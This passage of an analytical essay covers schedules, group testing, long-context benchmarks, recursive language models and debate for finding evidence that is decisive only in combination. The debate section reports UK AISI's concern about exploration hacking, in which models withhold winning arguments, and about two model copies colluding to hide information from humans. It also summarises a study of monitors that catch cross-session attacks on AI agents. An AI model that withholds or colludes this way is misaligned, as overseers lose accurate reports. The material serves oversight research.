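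The value of adapting also depends on how many sets there are. Abasi and Bshouty (2018), in *On Learning Graphs with Edge-Detecting Queries*, study e hidden pairs among n items. If a small chance of error is acceptable, fixing all the tests in advance takes on the order of e² × log n tests in the worst case. Three stages, each planned from the answers to the last, reduce this to the order of e × log n. The two expressions are equal for one pair, so adapting gains nothing there, but they differ by a factor of 26 for 26 pairs. Fixed tests do much better if the hidden sets are scattered at random instead of arranged in the worst way. Pham and Ta find randomly placed triples without adapting, using a number of tests proportional to the number of triples times log n.

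Known roles reduce the number of tests further. Bui and Scarlett (2023), in *Concomitant Group Testing*, analyse cases where a test is positive if it contains at least one item of each type, such as any of several camera failures together with any of several door openings. Five failures and four openings make 20 decisive pairs, for which the general formula of D'yachkov and colleagues gives about 370 tests. Bui and Scarlett's method has to find only the nine items, and for two types its number of tests grows as

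s₁ × log₂(n/s₁) + s₂ × log₂(n/s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the numbers of items of each type. Here that is 64, before a constant factor that the formula leaves out. The tests are again far larger than 25 items, so the saving is in working out which items matter.

### Do interacting factors usually have effects of their own?

Pooling and copying depend on an assumption that statisticians call effect heredity. A factorial experiment tests combinations of settings for several factors, such as the temperature and pressure of an industrial process. These factors can interact, as variables do in optimisation. Under effect heredity, interactions are more likely between factors that also have effects of their own. Both factors are expected to have such effects in the strong version, which matches pooling, and at least one is in the weak version, which matches copying.

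Experience from factorial experiments is probably too encouraging for the review of documents, because experimenters usually run each factor at its high setting in half of the trials, while telling events in a log are often rare. Suppose something happens only when two independent events coincide, each with probability q. The variance of the outcome is q²(1 − q²). Each event on its own accounts for q³(1 − q) of this, and the remaining q²(1 − q)² appears only when we consider both together. The share that needs both events is therefore

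(1 − q) / (1 + q)

With q = 1/2, as in a balanced experiment, this is one third, and each factor has a clear effect of its own. With q = 1/100, the rate of camera failures in the store-room example, it is 98%. So when both events are necessary, each can show a strong individual signal in an experiment but almost none in a log.

Genetics provides a closer comparison, because researchers search hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome, called loci, for variants associated with a disease or trait, and some variants may matter only in combination. The usual method tests one locus at a time. Marchini, Donnelly and Cardon showed in *Genome-wide strategies for detecting multiple loci that influence complex diseases* that a computer can test every pair instead, even at this scale. Testing so many pairs produces many chance associations, so researchers must require stronger evidence for each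 pair. Even with that requirement, testing all pairs often detected interacting loci more reliably than testing loci one at a time.

That work covered only three models of disease and deliberately left out models in which the loci had little or no individual effect. Evans, Marchini and colleagues (2006) simulated a much wider range in *Two-Stage Two-Locus Models in Genome-Wide Association*. With simulated data from only 1,500 people, testing all pairs found the two loci about 80% of the time when they explained 5% of the variation in a trait. A small scan of 100,000 markers contains about five billion pairs, which Evans and colleagues thought might take several days to test on a typical workstation of the time.

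They also tested two shortcuts that closely resemble pooling and copying. In the first, each locus had to pass an initial test on its own before the program examined the two as a pair. In the second, only one locus had to pass, and the program then paired it with every other marker in the genome.

| Method | What has to show an individual effect | Result when loci interacted |
|---|---|---|
| Both must pass (like pooling) | Both loci | Lost power in most cases as the first test became stricter, with small gains in a few |
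| Either may pass (like copying) | At least one locus | Lost power more slowly, but failed when neither locus had much effect alone |
| All pairs | Neither locus | Best overall |

For some of the more unusual models, the second shortcut lost power even when the first test passed every locus with a p-value below 0.5. About half of all irrelevant markers would pass at that threshold, so the shortcut missed pairs while hardly reducing the work. The problem wasn't limited to unusual models, because many quite simple ones had most of their effect in the interaction at some variant frequencies. Evans and colleagues conclude that, practical considerations aside, testing all pairs is preferable to either shortcut.

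Copying seems the better of the two shortcuts. *Optimal two-stage strategy for detecting interacting genes in complex diseases* (Ionita and Man, 2006) compared similar methods and found that the one needing only a single strong locus was more powerful overall. That method has a clear advantage when a weak locus interacts with a stronger one that the first stage detects easily.

Pooling flagged items usually uses a looser threshold than copying them into every cluster. Barhdadi and Dubé (2007), in *Two-stage strategies to detect gene × gene interactions in case-control data*, pooled every marker with a p-value below 0.05 or 0.1, but copied only markers that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. With 100,000 irrelevant markers, a threshold of 0.05 lets through about 5,000 by chance, which form about 12.5 million pairs. The corrected threshold seldom lets any through,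 and each marker that passes adds only about 100,000 pairs, one with each other marker. Reviewers can likewise pool many doubtful items, since each adds only one reading, whereas a copied item adds a reading in every cluster.

Niu, Zhang and Sha (2009), in *Application of seventeen two-locus models in genome-wide association studies by two-stage strategy*, tested 531,689 markers individually in real data on rheumatoid arthritis. They kept the 500 with the lowest p-values and examined every pair of those under 17 models. One pair was significant, with a p-value of 0.045 after correction for all the tests, which is weak evidence without confirmation in other data. The 500 markers form about 125,000 of the 141 billion possible pairs, so a pair of markers with no individual effects had less than one chance in a million of being examined.

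Geneticists can test all pairs because a computer does the comparing. Reviewers have to read the items themselves, but the 26-round schedule lets them check every pair among 625 items. This search doesn't depend on any item looking odd, so organisers who can run 26 rounds have little reason to rely on flags for pairs. The corresponding search for triples takes at least 728 rounds, so most organisers will have to rely on early signs of suspicion. They will miss triples whose items show no such signs unless a random round happens to bring them together.

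## What if the items share a cluster and the reviewer still misses the link?

The 26-round schedule gives one reviewer both the camera entry and the door entry, along with 23 others. That reviewer may read all 25 entries carefully and still not connect the two. The chance that a reviewer notices a jointly decisive set in a cluster of m items is the recognition rate, d(m). If p(m) is the chance of co-location with clusters of that size, one random round finds the set with probability

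p(m) × d(m)

### How large should a cluster be?

Larger clusters raise p, the chance that linked items share a cluster, but usually lower d, the chance that a reviewer then recognizes the link. For k linked items and clusters of size m, p grows roughly in proportion to m^(k−1). Doubling the cluster size is therefore worthwhile if d stays above half its previous value for pairs, a quarter for triples or an eighth for sets of four.

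To find the best size, we need to know how d falls. A convenient assumption is exponential decline:

d(m) = e^(−m/m₀)

Here m₀ is the cluster size at which the rate has dropped to 37%. The chance of finding the set in one round is then proportional to m^(k−1) × e^(−m/m₀). The logarithm of this is (k − 1) ln m − m/m₀, and its slope is (k − 1)/m − 1/m₀. The slope is positive for small clusters, negative for large ones and zero at the best size:

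m = (k − 1) × m₀

If m₀ is 50, the best cluster size is 50 for pairs and 100 for triples. The table applies this to the 625 items, treating clusters as equal in size even when that size doesn't divide 625.

| Cluster size | Recognition rate | Chance of finding a given pair per round | Chance of finding a given triple per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 1 in 85 | 1 in 6,600 |
| 25 | 61% | 1 in 43 | 1 in 1,160 |
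| 50 | 37% | 1 in 35 | 1 in 450 |
| 100 | 14% | 1 in 47 | 1 in 300 |
| 200 | 2% | 1 in 171 | 1 in 540 |

If the chances of finding a given pair are independent from round to round, finding it with 95% probability takes 127 rounds instead of 77 with clusters of 25. With clusters of 50, it takes 103 rounds.

At the best cluster size, reviewers notice only 37% of the pairs, 14% of the triples and 5% of the sets of four that share a cluster, whatever m₀ is. With smaller clusters, each reviewer would be more likely to notice a link, but reviewers would find fewer sets for the same amount of reading. If the organisers are unsure of m₀, a size that is too small is safer than one that is too large. For pairs, clusters half the best size keep about 82% of the best finding rate, and clusters twice the best size keep about 74%.

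Recognition could also fall because a larger cluster contains many more combinations. A cluster of 25 has 300 pairs, and a cluster of 50 has 1,225. If a reviewer can compare only 300 pairs, chosen at random, they will notice a decisive pair in a cluster of 50 only 24% of the time. The chance of finding the pair in each round then drops from 1 in 26 to 1 in 52, because doubling the cluster size halves the number of reviewers and so halves the total number of comparisons. The best cluster size for such a reviewer is the largest they can check completely.

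### Misses that repeat

If every meeting gave the reviewer a fresh and independent chance to notice the link, the probability of finding it within R rounds would be

1 − (1 − p × d)^R

But a reviewer may miss the same link every time. Two invoices might mean something only to a reviewer who knows that the two firms have the same owner, and a reviewer who doesn't know this will miss the link no matter how often they read the invoices together.

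The table compares two reviewers under random rounds with clusters of 25. Both recognise 50% of decisive pairs on average. One has an even chance of noticing any pair each time its two items share a cluster. The other always notices the same half of the pairs and never the rest.

| Rounds | Even chance at every meeting | Half always noticed, half never |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 40% | 32% |
| 77 | 78% | 48% |
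| 155 | 95% | 49.9% |
| 387 | 99.9% | 50% |

These two reviewers would score the same on a test that showed each link once. Under the planned schedule, where every pair meets once in 26 rounds, both find 50% of pairs the first time. Running the schedule again raises the first reviewer's total to 75% and leaves the second's at 50%. Real reviewers probably fall between these two. Whenever some links are harder to notice than others, the formula with an average d overestimates the share of links found, because the links that remain after several rounds are mostly the hard ones.

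Data from Huang and colleagues' work on TS-SetRank suggest that language models repeat their misses. For each query in the BRIGHT collection, they placed one relevant document in 30 batches and recorded whether a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters marked it as relevant. The model did so about 27% of the time. If it had that same chance on every query, independently each time, its yes-or-no judgments within a query would have a variance of about 0.20 (0.27 × 0.73). In batches of ten, the actual variance was only 0.062 when the batch stayed identical and 0.113 when both the other documents and the order changed. The model must therefore have recognised some documents nearly every time and others hardly ever.

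Dividing each variance by the share of misses gives the chance that a second reading succeeds after a first has failed.

| Second reading of a batch of ten | Chance of success after a miss |
|---|---|
| Same documents, same order | 9% |
| Same documents, new order | 14% |
| New companions, new order | 15% |
| If misses were independent | 27–28% |

If the decisive items are already in the same cluster, rereading it in a different order therefore helps the reviewer find the link almost as much as forming a new cluster would.

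Huang and colleagues use the same variances to estimate the sources of variability in judgments. The order of the documents and which other documents were in the batch together accounted for about 25% of the variability in batches of two and 45% in batches of ten. The rest came from the randomness with which a model chooses its words. The other documents alone accounted for about 9% at both batch sizes. They call these shares a heuristic because the sources aren't fully independent.

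The small effect of reading a document alongside others is weak evidence about items that matter only together. The other documents in each batch were random candidates from a keyword search, so few batches would have contained the one document that changes the meaning of another, as the passage on otters does for the passage on urchins. The model's average accuracy also showed no decline between batches of two (26%) and batches of ten (27%).

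Changing a reviewer's instructions may help it find links that it misses whatever order the items are in. *LongSocialBench* (2026) tested models on whole online discussion threads. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score from 60.0 to 66.7, but lowered that of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, from 42.0 to 39.9. These averages don't show whether the models noticed different things under the new instructions, which matters more for a second reading than the average score. A weaker reviewer that misses different things can be more useful than a second reading by a stronger one.

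### How language models cope with longer inputs

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can combine information from a whole text instead of finding one passage. The synthetic part strings together short texts such as headlines, reviews and text messages. The model has to classify each one and answer questions about the label counts, such as which label is most common or whether one became more frequent after a certain date. The table gives scores out of 100 for inputs of 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.

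| Model | 8K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

When Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct label beside each text, scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so classification was not the main difficulty. Some of the decline happened because models never answered. With inputs of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its reasoning allowance on 64% of the questions before giving an answer, although the input filled only a quarter of its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. GPT-5.2 attempted 32% of the questions at that length, compared with 83% for GPT-5, and often described the task as impossible. When it did answer, it was right more often than GPT-5 (53% against 45%). A review system should therefore record a refusal or an unfinished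 answer separately from a finding that nothing is there.

A more recent model, GPT-5.4, shows the same decline. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) gave it whole documents from the same synthetic test, and its score fell from 0.72 at 10,000 tokens to 0.48 at 320,000. On RULER, an older test that consists largely of finding planted facts, its score stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 at every length. There were only 30 OOLONG questions at each length, so a single score could easily be off by nine points, but the overall drop was 24 points. A model's success at finding planted facts is therefore a poor guide to how well it combines many facts.

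These declines do not by themselves justify small clusters. Doubling the cluster size is worthwhile for pairs as long as recognition falls by less than half, and GPT-5's score fell by about a quarter between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. However, OOLONG is only a rough stand-in for recognition, because each of its texts adds a little to a total, while recognizing a decisive pair requires the reviewer to notice a relation between two particular items.

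Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, come closer to testing relations. They gave models lists of random letter strings, each list about 128,000 tokens long, and asked them to find five consecutive "words" that met certain conditions. In one version, each word had to meet its own condition, such as containing certain letters. In another, the five words had to be in alphabetical order, so the model had to compare neighbours. Some lists contained eight near-misses, each in order except for one swapped pair. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with high reasoning effort.

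| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on single words | 87 | 95 | 93 |
| Alphabetical order | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Alphabetical order, near-misses scattered | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Alphabetical order, near-misses next to the answer | 98 | 70 | 64 |

The relation was much harder for GPT-5.4 and Gemini than the single-word conditions. (All of Opus's failures on the single-word task were refusals, so its 87% score understates its ability.) Comparing words also required more reasoning. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 scored 96% on single words but 2% on alphabetical order.

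Scattering the near-misses almost eliminated correct answers, while placing them beside the answer did no harm. Jain and Velingker speculate that a group of similar sequences stands out and draws the model to the right region. If so, organisers could help reviewers just by putting similar entries next to each other *within* each cluster. In lists made from real documents, however, scattered near-misses had much less effect. Opus fell from 61% to 49%, GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%, and Gemini rose from 6% to 11%.

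Accuracy depended on the number of items as well as the length of the text. When Jain and Velingker used shorter words, the list grew from about 26,000 words to 60,000 with no increase in tokens, and GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%, even with a much larger reasoning allowance than in the table. Growing a cluster by the same 2.3 times would raise the chance of co-location 2.3 times for pairs and 5.3 times for triples, which is too little to offset a ninefold fall in accuracy. These exact factors are unlikely to apply to documents, because the task is artificial and the words to compare are neighbours. The result does suggest measuring clusters in items as well as tokens, because a hundred one-line log entries may be harder to review than ten long memos.

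The camera and door entries are also hard to link because they share almost no wording. NoLiMa, a test that Jain and Velingker describe, removes most of the shared wording so that a model can't find the relevant fact simply by matching words. *Attention Reveals More Than Tokens* (2025) also identifies failures to retrieve facts, particularly what it calls latent facts, as the main bottleneck in reasoning over long texts. It found that relevant facts could be identified from a model's attention weights, which determine how strongly it draws on each part of the input, even when its written answer never mentioned them. Some misses may therefore happen after the model has registered the right item. If so, asking it to list possibly relevant items before answering might recover a few of them.

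### Measuring the best size

The three factors in Xu and colleagues' equation reflect three kinds of loss, which they call task noise, aggregator noise and model noise. Larger chunks reduce task noise because they separate fewer related items. But they increase model noise because workers make more mistakes with longer texts. The best chunk size can therefore lie in between.

Their experiments with Llama 3.1 70B on texts of 128,000 tokens include one task that follows this pattern and one that doesn't. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

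| Chunk size in tokens | Questions about a book | Naming a masked character |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 4,000 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 16,000 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 64,000 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Whole text | 0.56 | 0.18 |

Chunks of 16,000 tokens were best for questions about a book. Scores didn't vary smoothly with chunk size, since reading the whole text worked better than reading two halves. Character inference, the task on which splitting failed, improved steadily with chunk size. But even with the whole script, the model named the right character only 18% of the time, so failures of recognition must have contributed too. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens made no difference to character inference and lowered the best score on the book questions from 0.63 to 0.54.

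Xu and colleagues also prove that splitting a long enough text does better than a single reading if a single model's loss grows faster than linearly with the text's length and the loss from each chunk stays below a fixed limit. Loss here is the negative logarithm of fidelity, the fraction of the ideal score that a system keeps. The exponential d(m) used earlier is a borderline case, because its negative logarithm, m/m₀, grows linearly with size. Some models' loss grows much faster. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy at looking up one value in a long list of keys and values was perfect up to 32,000 tokens, 91% at 64,000 and 15% at 128,000, so the last doubling of length multiplied its loss by twenty. GPT-4o remained perfect throughout, so the best size depends heavily on the reviewer.

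Organisers can estimate how often reviewers miss the link by running a small trial. Xu and colleagues tried each chunk size on five randomly chosen documents. For Llama on the book questions, this gave the same best size as testing every document. Three documents weren't enough, because they gave a best size of 2,000 tokens instead of 16,000.

To test jointly decisive evidence, the organisers would need sets whose meaning they already know. They could give a reviewer each set alone, then among 10, 25 and 50 ordinary items, and repeat each test in several orders to see whether the same sets go unnoticed. Testing each set alone separates links the reviewer doesn't understand from links the reviewer misses only when other items are present. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) notes that existing tests generally don't use the same examples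 to measure how models use evidence in isolation and how they use the full context. Kumar's experiment with pairs of paragraphs is a partial exception, but it added only one irrelevant paragraph. Links that the organisers invent may be easier to notice than real ones, because the organisers have to think of them first.

### When is a larger context window enough?

If the whole corpus fits into one prompt, a model can read everything together and p is 1. Whether partitioning is still needed depends on d(N), the model's recognition rate when it reads the whole corpus.

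Suppose each of the 625 items is 200 tokens long, so a cluster of 25 has 5,000 tokens and the whole corpus has 125,000. Suppose also, for illustration, that GPT-5's recognition rates equal its scores on OOLONG. It would then detect a decisive pair 86% of the time in a cluster and 46% of the time in the whole corpus.

| Plan | Times the model reads the corpus | Chance of finding a given pair, if misses are independent | Chance if the same links are always missed |
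|---|---|---|---|
| One random round | 1 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Whole corpus in one prompt | 1 | 46% | 46% |
| Whole corpus, repeated | 26 | over 99.99% | 46% |
| 26-round schedule | 26 | 86% | 86% |

If the corpus is read only once, one large prompt is far better than a random round. It would remain better for pairs even if the model noticed only 4% of the links in the full text, and for triples even if it noticed only 0.2%.

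Partitioning becomes useful again when the organisers need more assurance than one reading provides. If the model always misses the same links in a long prompt, rereading it won't help, but the model may find some of them in smaller clusters. A sensible plan could therefore be to start with one reading of the whole corpus and then follow the schedule. The organisers can skip the schedule only if tests with known links show that the model already recognises enough of them in the full text, or that repeated readings find different links.

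Many corpora won't fit in a single context window anyway. If each of the 625 items were a 10,000-token report, they would total 6.25 million tokens, more than six times the million-token window that Sandlund used for GPT-5.4. A window of that size would still allow much larger clusters. The organisers could divide the reports into 49 groups of 12 or 13 and use the groups as the points of an affine plane of order 7. Each line of the plane would be a cluster of at most 91 reports, and eight rounds would bring every pair of reports together.

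Splitting a document can work as well as reading it in one large window, even when the task involves the whole text. Sandlund trained a small model to delegate parts of a document to copies of itself, each handling at most 8,000 tokens. On OOLONG's synthetic questions, it did about as well as GPT-5.4 did with the full text on documents longer than 40,000 tokens. Splitting suits those questions because the copies can add up their counts, but it doesn't suit evidence that is decisive only when read together.

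Splitting can also protect a decisive pair from decoys. Somebody who wants to hide the camera and door entries could add eight similar but innocent entries to the log. A model that reads the whole corpus would read all eight, and scattered near-misses severely hurt performance in Jain and Velingker's random lists. If the organisers divide the items randomly into clusters of 25, a cluster that contains both decisive entries has about a 74% chance of containing none of the decoys.

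## Can items be connected without being read side by side?

Every plan so far relies on one reviewer reading both the camera entry and the door entry in full. But a reader could see the link just as well knowing only "camera failed, 14 March" and "door opened out of hours, 14 March". If reviewers could pass that much detail upward about every item, a single round might be enough.

### What a summary has to keep

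Suppose the reviewer of cluster 5 writes a short summary for the top reader. If the summary lists signs of wrongdoing, the reviewer leaves out the camera failure, because its likelihood ratio is 1. If it lists the most important events, a broken lift probably comes before the camera failure. The reviewer of cluster 20 might mention the door, but the top reader would then have only one of the two items.

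The two summaries connect only if both keep the date. For other pairs, the crucial detail might be a name, a sum of money, a serial number or an odd turn of phrase. Nothing marks the camera entry as special, so the reviewer would have to record such details for all 25 entries, producing an index with one line per item.

If the entries average 200 tokens and each index line takes 20, the index has 12,500 tokens, compared with 125,000 for the corpus. Suppose each line has an independent 80% chance of keeping the detail that matters. Both halves of a pair then have a 64% chance of reaching the index, and all three members of a triple have a 51% chance. Random grouping needs about 26 rounds to give a pair the same chance of being read together, and about 505 rounds for a triple. The top reader must still notice the match among the index's 625 lines. Jain and Velingker's results for lists of short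 words suggest that this may be harder than reading 12,500 tokens of ordinary prose.

The 80% is the doubtful part. Suppose every entry contains 20 details and an index line has room for five. If reviewers choose their five at random, both lines for a pair include the crucial detail 1 time in 16, and all three lines for a triple include it 1 time in 64. If all reviewers fill in the same five randomly chosen fields, the chance is 1 in 4 for sets of any size. A standard form is therefore better than free choice when the link depends on entries agreeing in some field, although a form with no space for the crucial detail leaves it out of every line.

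Many AI systems rely on free-form summaries. In *compaction*, a model summarises what it has read whenever its context window fills up, then continues from the summary. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, object that compaction presumes some early details can safely be forgotten. A model that has read the camera entry but not yet the door entry has no basis for deciding whether to keep the camera entry.

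### Labels joined by a program

Zhang and colleagues propose leaving the text outside the model's context window and letting the model work on it through code. A recursive language model is an ordinary model inside a programming session, and it works as follows:

1. The system stores the whole text as a variable in the session. The main model receives only a brief description, such as the text's length, its opening and how to access the rest.
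2. The main model writes a program that can search the text, cut it into pieces and send any piece to a second model with a question.
3. The session runs the program and keeps the second model's answers in variables. Only a short extract of the program's output goes back to the main model.
4. The main model writes further programs until it has stored a final answer.

A program can call the second model inside a loop, so a few lines of code can start thousands of readings, and the answers don't have to fit into one context window. The second model may itself be a recursive language model. The recursion depth is the maximum number of levels below the main model, so at depth 0 the main model has only the programming session.

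To test this on pairs, Zhang and colleagues adapted OOLONG, the test of combining information from a whole text. Each text in their version, OOLONG-Pairs, lists general-knowledge questions, each with its date and the ID number of the user who asked it. The model has to work out which of six categories, such as place, person or number, each question belongs to. In each of the 20 tasks, it must find all pairs of users that meet a condition. In one task, the first user must have asked at least two questions with numerical answers, and the second at least one question about a place and one about a person.

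The table gives results for GPT-5 on texts of 32,000 tokens. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the model misses pairs or gives wrong ones.

| Method | F1 | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 0.1 | $0.16 |
| Compaction | 0.1 | $0.13 |
| Text in the prompt, with code and a second model | 28.4 | $1.11 |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 43.9 | $0.69 |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 58.0 | $0.33 |
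| Recursive, depth 3 | 76.0 | $0.39 |

GPT-5 can take in 272,000 tokens, so the entire text was in view when it failed the single reading. Some of that failure probably comes from writing the answer, which can run to thousands of pairs, rather than from reading. The compaction score is weak evidence about summaries, because a text this short may never have filled the window. A weaker model, Qwen3-Coder, reached only 23.1 at depth 1 and did no better at greater depths. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to coding errors, which spread with further levels of recursion.

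They also describe a run in which Qwen3-Coder split 787 questions into batches of 100 and had a second model label each batch. Ordinary code then picked out the 131 users who had asked a question in either of two categories and listed all 8,515 pairs in a few thousandths of a second. Qwen3-Coder then failed to submit this list. It repeated the work five times and gave a different answer, which was wrong.

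In that run, the second model labelled single questions and the code formed the pairs. No model compared one user with another. The same method would work on the store-room's log. Reviewers could label each entry with its date and role. If the 24 safeguard entries and 48 access entries from the earlier example of grouping by role are spread evenly over 30 nights, a program that joins them by date would return about 38 of the 1,152 possible pairs. A reviewer could check those 38 by reading about as much text as three clusters contain.

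Adding a third label, for the guard's absence, would not noticeably slow the program, but a schedule that brings every set of three items together needs at least 728 readings per item. Joining items by program therefore avoids most of the extra work that larger sets require.

### The condition has to come first

The program returns the camera and door entries only because somebody asked for a failed safeguard and an entry on the same night. In OOLONG-Pairs, each task includes both the categories and the condition. Many real searches have no such condition, for example a search for every contradiction in a collection of documents.

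*No More Free Lunch* (Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues, 2026) classifies tasks by how many small questions a system must ask as the corpus grows, where each question concerns only a few documents. Labelling 100 documents takes 100 questions, while finding all contradictions among them can take 4,950, one for each pair. By this measure, the reading in OOLONG-Pairs is the easier kind, like labelling. Zhang and colleagues describe the test as quadratic, but only the matching and the length of the answer grow with the square of the number of items.

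Singhal and colleagues assembled 22 tasks. In 12 of them the number of questions grows in proportion to the corpus, and in the other 10 it grows faster. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on each task separately. As the texts grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, its average score fell from 0.910 to 0.788 on the first 12 tasks and from 0.851 to 0.511 on the other 10.

They also tested block-sparse attention, which saves computation and resembles dividing a corpus. The model processes each document separately, and only the question and the answer can draw on all of them. This made almost no difference on the first group of tasks, but on the second it lowered the average score by 27% at 2,000 tokens and by 66% at 32,000, even though the documents were separated in only a quarter of the model's layers. The result suggests that a model often can't extract what matters from one document without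 knowing what to compare it with.

Singhal and colleagues consider it intractable for an agent to write out a check of every pair in a large corpus. The running example avoids this problem because it is small enough for a 26-round schedule to replace the separate checks with 650 cluster readings.

Later work on recursive language models has mostly made known kinds of join more reliable. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) replaced programs written by the model with a few fixed operations, such as splitting a text, filtering the pieces and pairing every item in one list with every item in another. This raised scores on OOLONG-Pairs by up to 28.6 points over the ordinary recursive version. The system plans the sequence of operations itself, so the model only has to understand the small pieces of text.

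Recursion can also lower scores. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports tests on the original OOLONG, where DeepSeek v3.2 improved from 0% to 42.1% at depth 1 but scored only 33.7% at depth 2. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% when it read the text directly, 60.0% at depth 1 and 55.0% at depth 2. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer et al., 2026) reports better results on OOLONG from giving the pieces to full agents with their own tools. With GPT-5, this system scored 81.4%, compared with 71.8% for a single coding agent and 64.4% for a recursive language model. OOLONG's questions require labels and totals, so neither set of results is evidence about links between particular items.

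*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) gives the clearest sign that the kind of join matters. It uses five tasks from Singhal and colleagues' collection, including one about contradictions in texts of a million tokens.

| Qwen3.8-27B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Direct reading | 7.9 |
| Recursive, no extra training | 19.1 |
| Recursive, trained by trial and error on other, shorter tasks | 18.7 |
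| Recursive, trained by trial and error on invented tasks | 20.8 |
| Recursive, trained on worked solutions to invented tasks | 39.8 |

The shorter tasks included OOLONG-Pairs, but training on them didn't help here. For the invented tasks, another model took separate examples from each benchmark, worked out a program that would solve them, and created new problems that the same program would solve. Training on those problems alone raised the score only a little. The score doubled only when the training included solutions that followed the program, so the improvement depended on knowing in advance what kinds of connection the test would require.

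Organisers who don't know the condition can try many conditions, since the labels are reusable and a join takes almost no time. But each join also returns pairs that match by coincidence. If every condition returns 38 pairs and a reviewer reads each pair separately, trying about 210 conditions takes as much reading as the 26-round schedule, which covers every pair whatever the condition.

### Debaters who can see the whole corpus

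A reader who has seen everything may notice a link that nobody asked for, and then only needs to point it out. Debate makes use of this. In the basic proposal, two debaters defend competing answers. Developers reward the winner during training, hoping that honesty becomes the best strategy because an honest opponent can expose a false argument.

In a debate, the debaters can search for the judge. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the theoretical ideal in a sketch of how debate might help show that an AI system is safe. If the debaters had unlimited computing power and played perfectly, and the debate included a form of cross-examination, a judge making only quick checks could reach the right answer to any problem in NEXP. This class includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read.

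In the store-room case, one debater could argue that there was a burglary and cite items 112 and 480. The judge looks up both entries, sees that they concern the same night and arrives at the ratio of 100. The other debater might answer with an entry that records a late delivery. The judge reads perhaps five entries out of 625, and checking a decisive set of k items adds only k readings. If one debater instead claims that nothing in the log points to a burglary, the other can refute this by citing just one pair.

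However, somebody still has to find the pair. If a debater that reads the whole corpus recognises 46% of decisive pairs (the illustrative rate used earlier for GPT-5), the debater arguing for a burglary will find this pair 46% of the time. The opponent doesn't improve those odds, because it denies the burglary and gains nothing by mentioning the pair. The debater arguing for a burglary could work through the 26-round schedule before the debate, but that would save reading only for the judge.

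A debater who knows of the link must also be willing to reveal it. UK AISI warns of *exploration hacking*, in which models avoid trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them. Two copies of one model might both withhold something they would rather humans didn't know. UK AISI has some early ideas for ruling this out but no robust method. UK AISI also assumes that human judgments reliably reward correct answers, but a judge who doesn't know that two firms have the same owner may not see why two invoices matter together.

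Another difficulty is the obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find with feasible effort. Such arguments are easy to make about a large corpus. A debater could support "no two entries point to a burglary" with 195,000 claims, one for each pair. The opponent may suspect that one of the claims is false without knowing which, and under the usual rules a debater who can't identify a flaw loses.

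In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed to avoid this problem, the opponent assigns each claim a probability instead of finding the flaw. UK AISI notes that this method needs a stability assumption, that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. A search for one hidden pair seems to violate this assumption. If each of the 195,000 claims independently has a 1 in 195,000 chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 63%. If each has a 1 in 19.5 million chance, it is 1%. The opponent would have to tell these two tiny per-claim probabilities apart. The problem disappears if a debater already knows the pair, since naming it takes a single claim.

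Now suppose that each of the 25 clusters has its own debate, and the debaters see only the entries in that cluster. Even with perfect play, all 25 debates would end in "no", because no debater has both halves of the pair. A simple remedy is to let debaters search the whole corpus, or an index of it, and cite items from other clusters. The debater in cluster 5 could then cite item 480, and the judge would have one more entry to read.

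### Agent sessions read singly, together and through a memory

Security monitors face a similar problem when the evidence of misuse is spread over many sessions with an AI agent. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three ways to read such logs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 either judged each session separately, read the whole log in one prompt, or read a memory of up to 50 entries that a scoring rule selected as the most telling. The test had 26 attack cases in an easier and a harder version, and 28 harmless cases, half of which looked suspicious.

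| What the model read | Attacks found, easier version (of 26) | Attacks found, harder version (of 26) | False alarms, ordinary cases (of 14) | False alarms, suspicious-looking cases (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sessions | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Whole log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Compact memory | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

In the harder version, reading the whole log found no more attacks than reading single sessions, even though every log fitted easily into the model's context window. But the two methods found partly different attacks. Reading the whole log found 5 of the 12 attacks that reading single sessions had missed, and missed 6 of the 14 that reading single sessions had found. Together the two methods found 19, and adding the compact memory raised the total to 21.

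When the model read the memory, it found seven attacks that it had missed in the whole log, and missed one that it had found in the whole log. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the advantage is plausible but not certain. The model also received different instructions when it read the memory, and Azarafrooz, who works for a security company, tested only one family of models. The fall in false alarms is also encouraging. But the scoring rule selects messages that stand out on their own, as reviewers do when they carry flagged items forward, so a memory of this kind would probably drop the camera entry.

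### When full items still have to meet

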